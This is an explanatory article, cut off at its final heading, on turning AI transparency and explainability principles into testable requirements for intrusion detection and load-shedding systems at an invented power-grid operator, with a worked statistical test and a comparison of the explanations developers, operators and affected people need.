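# Transparency and explainability requirements for AI in safety-critical networks: from ethical guidelines to engineering requirements

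## AI in safety-critical networks and what it means to explain it

A safety-critical network is a connected system whose failure can injure people or cut off essential services, such as a power grid, telecoms network, rail signalling system or air traffic control system. The organisations that run these networks increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot attacks, sort alarms and advise the staff on duty. A growing body of ethics guidelines, laws and technical standards requires this AI to be transparent and explainable. A transparency or explainability requirement makes that general demand specific enough for an engineer to build and an assessor to check, by stating what the system must make known, to whom, and in what form.

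### Office IT and operational technology

Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment, whereas office IT carries email and payroll. Examples of OT include the controller that sets railway points and the relay that opens a circuit breaker. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

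Staff can restart a payroll server when it malfunctions, but restarting a controller in the middle of a continuous process may not be an option, and operational technology (OT) staff often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT commonly lasts ten to fifteen years, and some of it more than twenty, compared with three to five years for office equipment. IT departments worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data, whereas OT puts human safety first and the running of the process second. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

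An AI intrusion detector that automatically blocked every suspicious message might block the command that opens a breaker during a fault, which is a good reason to send its output to a person first. Many older OT devices also lack error logging, so the records needed for a later explanation may not exist unless someone adds a way to collect them.

### Where the AI sits

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard division of an industrial network into levels, from field sensors at the bottom to business systems at the top. Near the bottom, small pre-trained models in local controllers flag anomalies or help keep equipment in a safe state. Higher up, models check incoming measurements for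 early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and advise the people supervising the site. On the business networks, AI combines operational technology (OT) data with office data to detect threats. CISA places large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, mostly at this top level too, where they work on data the company has exported from the OT side.

Control rooms also use machine learning for forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers forecasting and real-time recommendations to its operators. Developers are now building similar tools with language models. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, which combines language models with a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) to advise control-room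 staff. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) describes a dashboard that applies an AI model to the control room's alarms. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an AI agent (AI that operates other software by itself) that runs the control room's analysis tools and briefs the operators. All of these sources come from people building or promoting the tools, so they are better evidence of where the industry is heading than of how good the advice is.

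According to CISA, LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Using an LLM to advise a person is consistent with this view, as long as the person really makes the decision.

A separate team, the security operations centre (SOC), watches an organisation's networks for attacks and handles alerts. Detection tools produce the alerts, and analysts triage them, deciding whether each one shows a real threat and needs action. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI that helps after detection into four stages: filtering out probable noise, ranking what remains, joining related alerts into a single incident, and using LLMs to summarise incidents and help investigate them. Only a small subset of its 87 core studies offer evidence from a working SOC. The rest rely on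 public benchmarks, simulations or weaker evidence.

### An invented grid operator

Take a company that runs a regional power grid. The company is invented, and so are its two AI systems and every figure about them. ("Grid operator" means the company. "Operator" alone means a person who acts on a system's output while the network is running, such as a control-room engineer or a security analyst.)

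System A is an intrusion detector. Its developers trained it on past network traffic, some of it malicious. It scores each new event on the network, such as a login, a file transfer or a command to a substation. When the score passes a threshold, System A sends an alert to the company's security operations center (SOC), where an analyst decides what to do.

System B supports load-shedding decisions. When power stations cannot meet demand, the control room must quickly disconnect some customers or risk the whole grid failing. System B uses the size of the shortfall, the load on each line and a register of sites such as hospitals to rank the lines to disconnect. A control-room engineer accepts or changes the ranking.

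System A produces hundreds of small decisions a day, while System B matters a few times a year, and each time homes lose power. Investigation will usually show whether one of System A's alerts was real, but once the engineer has disconnected a line, nobody can see what would have happened if they had disconnected a different one. The law may also class the two systems differently.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

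Transparency means that information about an AI system, including its purpose, data, limits, logs and reasons, is available to those entitled to it. For example, System A's supplier would provide transparency by handing over a document stating that the training data came from office traffic and only two substations, and that the detector has never been exposed to an attack on the other forty. This information concerns the whole system, and people can use it without a specific alert to examine.

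Explainability is a system's ability to give a particular person understandable reasons for an output or for its general behaviour. For example, an alert from System A might include a note that an engineering workstation sent a breaker command at 03:12 and had never sent one before. A SOC analyst can act on that note, but it would mean little to a customer, so the definition refers to a particular person.

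A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output without any additional tool. If System B were a list of six rules, beginning with "never disconnect a line that feeds a hospital", an engineer could apply them by hand and reach the same ranking. A neural network with millions of parameters cannot be followed this way, so its developers have to add a separate method that generates explanations. Those explanations may be wrong about the model, a risk that does not arise when the engineer can read the model's rules directly.

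A system can have one of these properties without the other. A supplier could publish every parameter and training record of System A, and the analyst might still have no idea why alert 412 fired. Another supplier could give a reason for each alert but refuse to disclose what data the model learned from.

Authors define the terms differently, though most agree that transparency is broader than explainability. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) describe explainability research as a "model-close" strand of transparency. They also include matters that analysing a model would not reveal, such as trade secrets and users' understanding of data and algorithms. CISA uses "explainability" for the reasons behind individual decisions and "transparency" for how the system as a whole works. It encourages infrastructure owners to try interpretable models and explanation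 tools where they can, but calls it an open question whether such techniques are adequate for operational technology.

### Why most alerts are false

Any event that reaches System A is either malicious or benign, and System A either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is an alert on a malicious event, and a false positive is an alert on a benign one. A false negative is a malicious event without an alert, and a true negative is a benign event without an alert.

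Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious events that trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that malicious events triggered. Suppliers tend to advertise recall, but an analyst's daily work depends mostly on precision.

Suppose System A examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones.

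| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious events | 99 true positives | 1 false negative |
| 999,900 benign events | about 1,000 false positives | about 998,900 true negatives |

The analysts therefore receive about 1,099 alerts, and the precision is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.09$$

Only about 9% of the alerts are real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all events correctly. The cause is the base rate, the proportion of events that are malicious. Benign events outnumber malicious ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate on benign events can produce far more false alerts than real ones. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of events correctly, so overall accuracy is of little use here.

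Detecting more attacks would hardly improve precision, which would still be about 9% even if System A caught all 100. For half the alerts to be real attacks, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.01%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument for a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two in three alerts to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 benign records. Nobody had yet measured how many false intrusion alarms a person will tolerate, so Axelsson drew on studies of power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, and at System A 91% of alarms are false.

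Real SOCs can look worse than System A. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks. This is not quite comparable with System A's 9%, because at least another 27% came from failed attacks, which the calculation above would count as malicious. The centre also runs an unusually open research network. Still, 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly matched a pattern but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

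The term comes from an earlier interview study, parts of which are now dated. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Its title comes from a lead analyst's remark, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." When practitioners explained what they meant by a false positive, most of that 99% turned out to be benign triggers. For example, one SOC had a customer who sold a piece of furniture known as a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the alarm off because a real attack would look the same.

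Anyone who can see which words the tool matched will dismiss that alarm in seconds, but the interviewees often could not see them. Commercial tools gave them a single generic sentence and kept the detection logic secret, and one incident responder said he "can't have really high respect" for such alarms. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so the complaints are mainly about conventional products. System A's problem is probably harder, because a vendor could disclose the reason behind a secret hand-written rule, whereas a learned detector may have no written reason to disclose. The sample was also small, mostly British and far from random. However, the base-rate arithmetic is unchanged, and Ndichu and colleagues still count the base rate as a primary driver of alert fatigue in 2026.

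This is why an analyst asks for reasons. At five minutes an alert, checking System A's daily output takes about 92 hours, 83 of which go on false alarms. A score of 0.97 does not help much, since the false alarms have high scores too. The analyst needs details to compare with information that System A doesn't have. If the alert names the workstation and the 03:12 command, for example, the analyst can check whether a maintenance crew was at that substation overnight. Experiments are needed to test whether such reasons improve decisions, because a plausible reason could also lead a tired analyst to dismiss one of the 99 real alerts.

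Adding reasons to alerts does not help with an attack that System A misses, because there is no alert. In the supercomputing data, network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced. The SOC's protection against such attacks is transparency in the wider sense, starting with the supplier stating frankly what the detector cannot detect.

### What an explanation is for

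The analyst and the control-room engineer both need to make a better decision now, but the engineer has less time because supply is already falling short when System B gives its ranking. Even an accurate explanation is no use to the engineer if it takes ten minutes to read.

Developers want explanations to help them find faults in the model. If every attack in System A's training data came from a security exercise that ran at night, the detector might learn to treat nighttime activity as a sign of an attack. Its test results would still look excellent as long as the test data came from the same exercise. An explanation that shows how heavily the detector's scores depend on the time of day would expose the fault. CISA lists difficulty diagnosing and correcting errors, and longer recovery times, among the problems with AI that nobody can explain.

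The remaining purpose is to account for a decision afterwards. Suppose the engineer follows System B and disconnects a line that feeds a care home missing from the register. Months later, a regulator, a court or a resident's family may ask why that line was disconnected rather than another. The engineer's memory will not be enough to answer them. Someone has to be able to retrieve the data System B had, the model version that was running, its recommendation and what the engineer saw on the screen. That is possible only if the company decided to log this information before the shortfall began.

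## How an ethical principle becomes a testable requirement

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of ethics guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 of them and found transparency in 73, compared with 68 for justice and fairness. No principle appeared in all 84.

The 73 documents recommend very different things. The reviewers counted explainability, interpretability, disclosure and even "communication" under the same heading. Some documents recommended disclosing source code, and others the system's limits, the laws that apply to it or the money invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups proposing audits, while technical solutions came mostly from private companies. Two engineers working from different documents could build systems with almost nothing in common.

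The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, list transparency as one of seven requirements, alongside human oversight, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and the well-being of society and the environment. The guidelines divide transparency into traceability (being able to reconstruct what the system did), explainability and communication, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *IEEE P7001*.

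The group also issued an assessment list, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a government web page, describes as an aid to verifying each of the seven requirements. The list is a self-assessment tool, so the organisation supplying the answers has an interest in a good result. The seven requirements are also looser than engineering requirements, which must be specific enough to check.

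National AI guidelines tend to cover transparency and explainability briefly. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, collected the relevant passages from the guidelines of ten leading AI countries. For nine of the ten, the passages totaled fewer than 200 words, and the shortest total was 73. This brevity is reasonable for a principle that has to cover hospitals and banks as well as substations, but the people who build or buy a particular system have to work out the details.

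### Why "the system shall be transparent" cannot be tested

Suppose the contract for System A, the grid operator's intrusion detector, says "The system shall be transparent." The supplier delivers a 400-page manual on the training data and the model's architecture, and considers the requirement met. The head of the SOC disagrees, because alert 412 came with only a score. Both interpretations are reasonable, and no measurement could show which is right, because the requirement doesn't specify what information the system must provide or to whom. "The system shall be explainable" would lead to the same disagreement.

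The word "explainable" means little on its own. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) states formally that a system is explainable only with respect to some matter, for some target group, and by some means of producing the explanation. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, one of the first papers to bring the subject into requirements engineering, Kohl, Baum and colleagues (2019) likewise complained that people who demand explainability often leave it unclear what they mean.

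*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) gives the fullest definition, drawing on 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. A system is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, for an addressee in a context, if and only if some explainer can give information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The explainer may be the system itself or something else. The supplier's manual may well meet this definition for a developer with a week to study it, but it does not for an analyst at 3 a.m. Because the definition depends on whether the addressee understands, it can be tested with the questionnaires and usability tests researchers already have for measuring understanding.

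Researchers often skip the step of defining explainability. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that adjust their own behaviour while running, and found a definition, even an implicit one, in only 56.

An explainability requirement that names its addressee and aspect must also be verifiable. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a guideline of ten properties that a well-written explainability requirement should have. One is verifiability, which means that objective criteria or tests exist to decide whether a system satisfies the requirement. The guideline advises specifying times, counts or percentages and avoiding words like "user-friendly".

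Obaidi and colleagues also built a writing tool around the guideline, using a language model, and asked 18 software developers to rate the results. Of the requirements written with the tool, the one developers found hardest to implement called for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It suggested tooltips and clearer error messages but didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could tell that they had worked. Obaidi and colleagues also warn against too much detail, which can make a requirement impossible to build.

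### Four questions from sixteen organisations' guidelines

In *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022) make the most direct attempt to turn ethics guidelines into requirements. They collected the published AI guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Nine sold software or professional services, two were public bodies, and five were consumer businesses, including an electricity transmission operator and two telecoms companies.

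The researchers first went through the guidelines line by line, marking every quality the organisations wanted their AI to have. Two of them then separately labelled the passages on transparency word by word, using labels from the definition by Chazette and colleagues, and settled their disagreements in meetings. For example, if a company promised to tell its customers clearly where and why it used AI, the researchers recorded "customers" as the addressee.

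Fourteen of the 16 organisations had a guideline on transparency, and 13 of those 14 treated explainability as part of it. The most common reason they gave was to build and keep users' trust. The researchers used the labels to build a model of four questions that an explainability requirement should answer.

| Question | Answers in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| To whom? | Customers (7 organisations), users (4), and partners and other stakeholders, employees, or developers (1 each) |
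| What? | The AI's purpose, role and capabilities, its inputs and outputs, its behaviour and algorithms, the data it uses, its limitations |
| In what situation? | While someone uses the system (4), builds it, tests it or audits it (1 each) |
| Who explains? | The AI itself (1), a separate explanation tool (1) |

The answers become sparser towards the bottom of the table. The organisations listed many things to explain, but only two of the 16 mentioned who or what would explain them, and neither gave a concrete example of a tool. Only four mentioned giving explanations at the moment of use, when a SOC analyst handling an alert needs them most. Published guidelines are partly a message to customers, which may be why customers appear in them so often. Balasubramaniam and colleagues caution that the guidelines may not reflect what the organisations do in practice.

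The paper also offers a one-sentence template with blanks for the addressee, the aspect, the system, the explainer and the context. It is modelled on the "user story", a format software teams use to record what a user wants. For System A, the completed sentence might read: "As a SOC analyst, I want to get an explanation of why an alert fired, from System A itself, when I am triaging that alert." This is a big improvement on "the system shall be transparent", because the supplier can no longer satisfy the requirement with a manual. But the template has no blank for a threshold, so System A could attach "unusual activity detected" to every alert and the supplier could argue that the analyst had received an explanation.

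A year later, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* by trying out the model and template with practitioners. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the participants came from Solita, a Finnish technology company, and took part in interviews and a workshop. The study produced lessons and good practices for defining explainability requirements. Staron, a software engineering professor, highlights its advice to use multidisciplinary teams in a summary of the paper, *Transparency and explainability of AI…*. That advice fits System A well because a developer knows which inputs the model uses, an analyst knows which ones are quick to check, and neither is likely to know what a regulator will want to see two years later.

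The evaluation covered how requirements are written, not whether systems built to them give accurate explanations or whether those explanations help anyone make better decisions. The 2022 paper listed the use of explainability requirements in testing among the group's long-term plans. *Candidate solutions for defining explainability requirements*, the group's 2024 literature review, found 30 recommended practices, but it also found that nobody had evaluated most of the proposed solutions in real projects. The four questions are a good checklist, but the evidence so far shows only that practitioners can work with them.

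### Explainability competes with other qualities

Requirements engineers usually separate functional requirements, which state what a system does, from non-functional or quality requirements, which state how well it does it or within what limits. For example, a requirement to send an alert when a score passes a threshold is functional, while a requirement that the alert arrive within two seconds is a quality requirement. Kohl and colleagues argued in 2019 that explainability is a quality requirement, like security and reliability, and that engineers should elicit, specify and verify it in the same way. Their long-term aim was a standard process for certifying software as explainable.

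Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards explainability as a functional requirement*, argue that explainability is an essential function rather than a non-functional requirement. In practice, a specification for System A needs both functional and non-functional requirements, because "display the reasons" describes what the system does and "the reasons are accurate" describes how well it does it.

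Treating explainability as a quality is useful mainly because engineers expect qualities to conflict. In *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, Chazette and Schneider (2020) surveyed 107 users of everyday software and reported that explanations can make software easier to understand, but badly designed ones can make it worse to use. Chazette and colleagues then catalogued 57 qualities that explainability may affect. The effects on some, such as debugging and auditability, are almost entirely positive. Explanations can either help or harm privacy, security and performance. For the ability to respond in real time, the catalogue lists only possible harm, because producing explanations takes computing power and may need extra logging.

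At the grid operator these conflicts are easy to find:

- **Speed.** System B, which ranks the lines to disconnect when supply falls short, has to deliver its ranking while the engineer can still act on it. An explanation that delays the ranking by a minute could do more harm than having none. Even a quick one may distract the engineer, a safety risk that Chazette and colleagues list.
- **Privacy.** An explanation of alert 412 may have to cite a login, which shows when a named technician was working.
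- **Security.** Anyone who learns exactly which behaviour raises System A's score has also learned what to avoid.

*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, adds conflicts over cost and precision to the list. It credits Kohl and colleagues with proposing to manage such conflicts with a softgoal graph, a diagram in which each quality is a node and each link shows whether one quality helps or hurts another. Drawing the graph makes the engineers confront the conflict before they build the system, though they still have to resolve it themselves. For the login record, they might decide that System A shows the analyst the technician's job role and reveals the name only if the analyst escalates the alert.

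*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), which draws on 79 papers and interviews with 19 practitioners, puts this trade-off analysis before designing the explanations. That order makes sense for System B, where the time limit rules out some explanation methods from the start.

It is less clear how much accuracy a system must give up to be explainable. Chazette and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, reasoning that a model simple enough to read may predict less well. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) call this trade-off "supposed" and re-examine it in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The grid operator can settle the question for its own case by building a simple detector, running it on the same traffic as System A and counting the attacks each one misses.

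Later work lists the same conflicts and adds evidence on why projects handle them badly. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) still warns that explainability may worsen performance, security and development cost. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) argues that explainability is never an isolated requirement, and uses a traffic-management system as a case to work out the other requirements that support it.

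Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety, which they already knew how to specify, and when they wrote the explainability requirements they were unsure how to make them measurable. The findings are preliminary and come from one company, but the participants had experience of AI projects and were working on a safety feature, and they still had the same difficulty that arose with the mathematics app.

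### One requirement for System A, from principle to test

The principle is the EU expert group's transparency requirement, and specifically its explainability part. The four questions narrow it down.

The audience is the SOC analyst on shift. A developer or a disconnected customer would need a different requirement.

Deciding what an explanation should contain takes more work. Asking analysts whether they want an explanation is a poor guide, because people tend to say yes when they aren't shown the drawbacks, which Obaidi and colleagues call the "why-not mentality". Watching analysts triage alerts is more informative. Suppose the developers do this and notice that analysts keep opening the raw logs to look for something they can check against the maintenance calendar. System A scores each event together with the same machine's log records from the previous 24 hours, so the developers require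 each explanation to cite the records that raised the score. They set a maximum of five records because the analyst has about five minutes per alert.

The situation is triage, so the records have to arrive with the alert. The explainer is System A itself.

Obaidi and colleagues recommend that each requirement cover exactly one thing, which gives two requirements here:

> **A1.** When System A sends an alert, it shall show the SOC analyst, within two seconds, one to five log records that raised the score. **A2.** In at least 95% of alerts, removing the cited records and rescoring the event shall bring the score below the alarm threshold.

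The second sentence contains the fit criterion, the measurable threshold for deciding whether the system meets the requirement. It is based on the idea that if System A raised an alert because of these records, it should not raise the alert without them.

Alert 412, for example, scored 0.97 against an alarm threshold of 0.90. System A cites three records: two failed logins and a login from an unfamiliar address. The tester deletes all three and runs the event through the model again. The score drops to 0.41, so the alert passes the test. Another alert scores 0.95, and still scores 0.93 after the tester deletes the cited records. This alert fails the test because something else was keeping the score up, which means the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

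The tester repeats this for 1,000 alerts drawn at random from several weeks of traffic that the developers have not seen. System A passes on 960 of them.

That is 96%, and it is tempting to sign the form. But the tester has measured a sample, and another 1,000 alerts might have produced 948 passes or 970. A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For a proportion close to 100%, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

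$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p = 0.96$ is the observed pass rate, $n = 1{,}000$ is the number of alerts, and $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence, which is unrelated to the 95% in the requirement. The interval runs from about 94.6% to 97.0%. Because it contains 95%, the test has not yet shown whether System A meets A2.

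With 1,000 alerts, 964 passes would have been enough. Alternatively, the tester can collect more data. If the pass rate stays at 96%, about 1,830 alerts would raise the lower end of the interval to 95%, and System A produces that many in less than two days. Alerts from just two days might be unrepresentative, though, because one faulty maintenance script can set off hundreds of nearly identical alerts. The company should also fix the sample size and the pass rule before the test starts. Otherwise the supplier can keep adding alerts and stop as soon as the lower end reaches 95%.

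A2 has a worse problem. Only about 9% of System A's alerts are real attacks, so a random sample of 1,000 alerts contains around 90. If all 40 failures were among those 90, System A would still have a 96% pass rate despite giving wrong explanations for nearly half of the real attacks. The company therefore needs to apply the same threshold separately to a sample of confirmed attacks. These are scarce, so it may have to stage some.

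This test also cannot check some reasons. The breaker command at 03:12 was suspicious because that workstation had no earlier ones on record, and the tester cannot delete a record that does not exist. For such alerts, the tester could instead add an invented earlier command and check that the score falls. Deletion is only one way to measure fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. The gaps it leaves in the log may affect the model's score for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

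### Present, accurate and useful

A1 and A2 test different things. A1 checks that the information is present. A script can verify it by confirming that every alert has between one and five records attached and that they arrived in time. The draft of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, relies on checks of this type: according to Winfield and colleagues, the assessor decides whether a given transparency property is demonstrably there or not. A2 checks that the explanation is accurate about the model. Neither involves a person making a decision, so the company needs a third requirement:

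> **A3.** In a trial on alerts whose true cause is known, analysts who see the cited records shall miss no more real attacks than analysts who see only the score, and shall spend at least 20% less time on false alerts.

The tester cannot run A3 overnight because it takes analysts away from their shifts. It also requires a set of alerts that someone has already investigated. The company would randomly assign analysts to see the records or only the score, and would have to include enough real attacks to detect a difference in how many each group misses. With ten attacks, one extra miss could easily be luck.

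System A could meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. Five records picked at random would satisfy A1 if the script is the only check, because the script cannot test whether those records raised the score. An accurate explanation can also be unhelpful, as when it correctly cites a login from an unfamiliar address but the analyst cannot tell whether the user is a contractor or an intruder.

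An explanation can improve decisions without being accurate. Suppose System A attached the line "Check the maintenance calendar" to every alert. Analysts might well dismiss false alerts faster, and System A might pass A3, although the line contains no information about why any alert fired. It would not help a developer find a fault in the model or an investigator reconstruct the decision a year later. A3 therefore can't replace A2, even though the SOC is paying for better decisions.

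The definition by Chazette and colleagues suggests testing what the analyst has understood, which falls somewhere between A2 and A3. The company could show analysts an alert with its explanation and ask them to predict whether System A would still have raised it without the failed logins. This is cheaper than a full trial and would catch explanations that are accurate but unreadable. But an analyst could get every answer right and still trust the detector on the alerts where it is wrong.

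### The box-ticking objection

A sceptic could reply that this precision makes matters worse, because once a number is in the contract, the supplier will work towards the number. To exploit A2, the supplier could tune System A so that most alerts score barely above 0.90 and deleting almost any record would bring the score below that. Or the supplier could write a program that tries different sets of five records until it finds one whose deletion cancels the alert. Every alert for which such a set exists would then pass, even if an analyst could not understand the records. The original purpose, that people should understand the system they depend on, would have been forgotten.

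The objection is serious, but parts of it have technical answers. The tester can detect scores bunched just above the threshold by deleting the same number of records at random and comparing the results. If random deletion cancels the alert nearly as often as deleting the cited records does, a 96% pass rate means little. A3 guards against the search program, because a set of records that analysts cannot interpret is unlikely to save them time.

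Vague requirements also invite box-ticking. When practitioners at Daimler Truck validated their explainability requirements, Habiba and colleagues found that they often discussed whether the wording was clear rather than whether the explanations would help a user understand or decide anything. They had no measurable acceptance criteria to discuss. A supplier can claim to meet "The system shall be transparent" by producing any document, and nobody can prove the claim wrong. If a supplier games A2, someone else can at least recalculate the number it reported.

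That does not fully resolve the worry. Obaidi and colleagues asked practitioners which properties of a requirement mattered most, and correctness was among the most frequent choices. The researchers still left it out of their guideline, because nobody can judge from the text of a requirement whether it matches what people need. A2 might be unambiguous and verifiable but still wrong, for example if the analysts would have been better off with a link to the maintenance calendar and no explanation of the model. Testing A2 could not reveal this, however many alerts the tester ran. Testing A3 could, if the company added a group of analysts who had only the calendar, but A3 is also the most expensive of the three requirements, so a team running late is most likely to drop it.

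## What developers, operators and affected people each need explained

Requirements A1 to A3 all concern the SOC analyst. System A also has developers, who build, test and maintain it, and affected people, who bear the consequences of its decisions without running it, such as a customer who loses power. The IEEE 7001 standard divides stakeholders more finely, and Europe's aviation regulator separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those for the people using a system. These three groups are enough to show why one explanation rarely works for everyone.

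| | Developer | Operator | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | When does the model go wrong, and why? | Is this output right, and what should I do now? | Why me, and how do I get a mistake corrected? |
| Time | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes | Usually weeks, after the event |
| Knowledge | The model and its data | The network and its staff | Their own circumstances |
| Suitable form | Error statistics, test results, records of the training data | A short reason with the evidence attached | A few plain sentences and someone to contact |

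At 02:41 one December night, a substation technician's account at the grid operator logs in from an unfamiliar address after two failed attempts, and System A raises alert 412. The analyst can't find the technician on the on-call rota and suspends the account. The technician has swapped shifts with a colleague, but nobody has updated the rota. A few weeks later, supply falls 30 megawatts (MW) short of demand. The control-room engineer accepts System B's ranking and disconnects lines 14, 22 and 31. Line 14 feeds a care home that is missing from the register.

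### Developers need patterns

Developers want to know what the model has learned, what is missing from its training data and which kinds of event it gets wrong. They seldom care why a particular alert fired, unless it is one of many with the same fault. Researchers call an explanation of the whole model "global" and an explanation of one output "local".

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that only shows up across many cases. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and helped build an AI agent that gathers the evidence on an alert and drafts the analyst's report. Six of the SOC's other analysts then used it on 108 tickets (a ticket is the SOC's record of an alert and how it was resolved). The agent called 40 of the alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Of those 26, 15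 came from the same detection rule, which fires on a tunnelling service that students on that network commonly use. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools provided that information. Any one of these cases might look like sensible caution, but a developer who sees all 15 together can spot the missing fact and add it.

The agent also mistakenly reported that a malware sample had been found on the machine, when an alert had only cited the sample as background documentation. A developer needs the agent's intermediate steps to find the cause of an error like that. Banstola and colleagues' system keeps every query and raw response.

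For the two events at the grid operator, the developers might get these explanations:

> Alert 412 scored 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90. Without the three cited records, it scores 0.41. Last month 420 alerts cited a login from an unfamiliar address, and 3 of them were attacks. On-call technicians accounted for 310 of the false alerts, and the training data contain no on-call shifts.

> Line 14 ranks first of 62 lines. It has a load of 12 MW, and the register lists no priority site on it. The register is 11 months old. In 20 simulated shortfalls, correcting the register changed the top three lines 6 times.

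Each of these gives the developers something to fix, even though System B's ranking method may be working as designed. The analyst's explanation of alert 412 would be much less useful to the developers, because each of the 310 false alerts looks reasonable by itself.

### Operators need evidence they can check in time

The analyst and the engineer both have little time to read an explanation, and both probably work with other people. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes teams in control centres as working under time pressure, and it lists team communication among the things AI should support there. An engineer should therefore be able to read System B's reasons aloud to a colleague.

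> Alert 412: a substation technician's account logged in at 02:41 from an address it has never used, after two failed attempts (three records attached). About 1 in 140 alerts of this kind is an attack. If the technician is not on the on-call rota, suspend the account and escalate.

> The system recommends disconnecting lines 14, 22 and 31. This frees 32 MW, and you need 30 MW. The register lists no priority site on these lines, but it is 11 months old. Line 9 could be disconnected instead of line 14, which frees 10 MW.

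The analyst's version leaves out the score of 0.97 and gives the track record of similar alerts instead. An analyst could easily read 0.97 as a 97% chance of an attack, which would be badly wrong. But a track record of "1 in 140" may encourage a tired analyst to close the alert without looking at the rota, so the company would have to test that wording in a trial like A3.

Operators also need to know when a system's input differs from the data it was trained on. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, lists this as one of the helpful things to disclose to users. System A's training data covered only two substations, so an alert from any of the other forty should carry a warning. The review also cautions against giving users excessive or unnecessary information, and a warning that appears on nearly every substation alert will soon become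 excessive.

The university SOC's experience suggests that the form of the evidence matters a great deal. At first the agent described in text what it had found in each source. The text was correct, but the analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. Their distrust was reasonable, because a language model can invent a search result. The researchers then added software, separate from the model, that took a screenshot of each source page. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it.

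Analysts reused at least part of the agent's draft in 91% of all tickets, although they agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Banstola and colleagues had no control group, the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and a reused draft can be wrong. Still, the analysts seem to have been missing facts about the alert from a source they already trusted. The screenshots provided those facts, but no information about how the model reasons.

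### What security staff say they want

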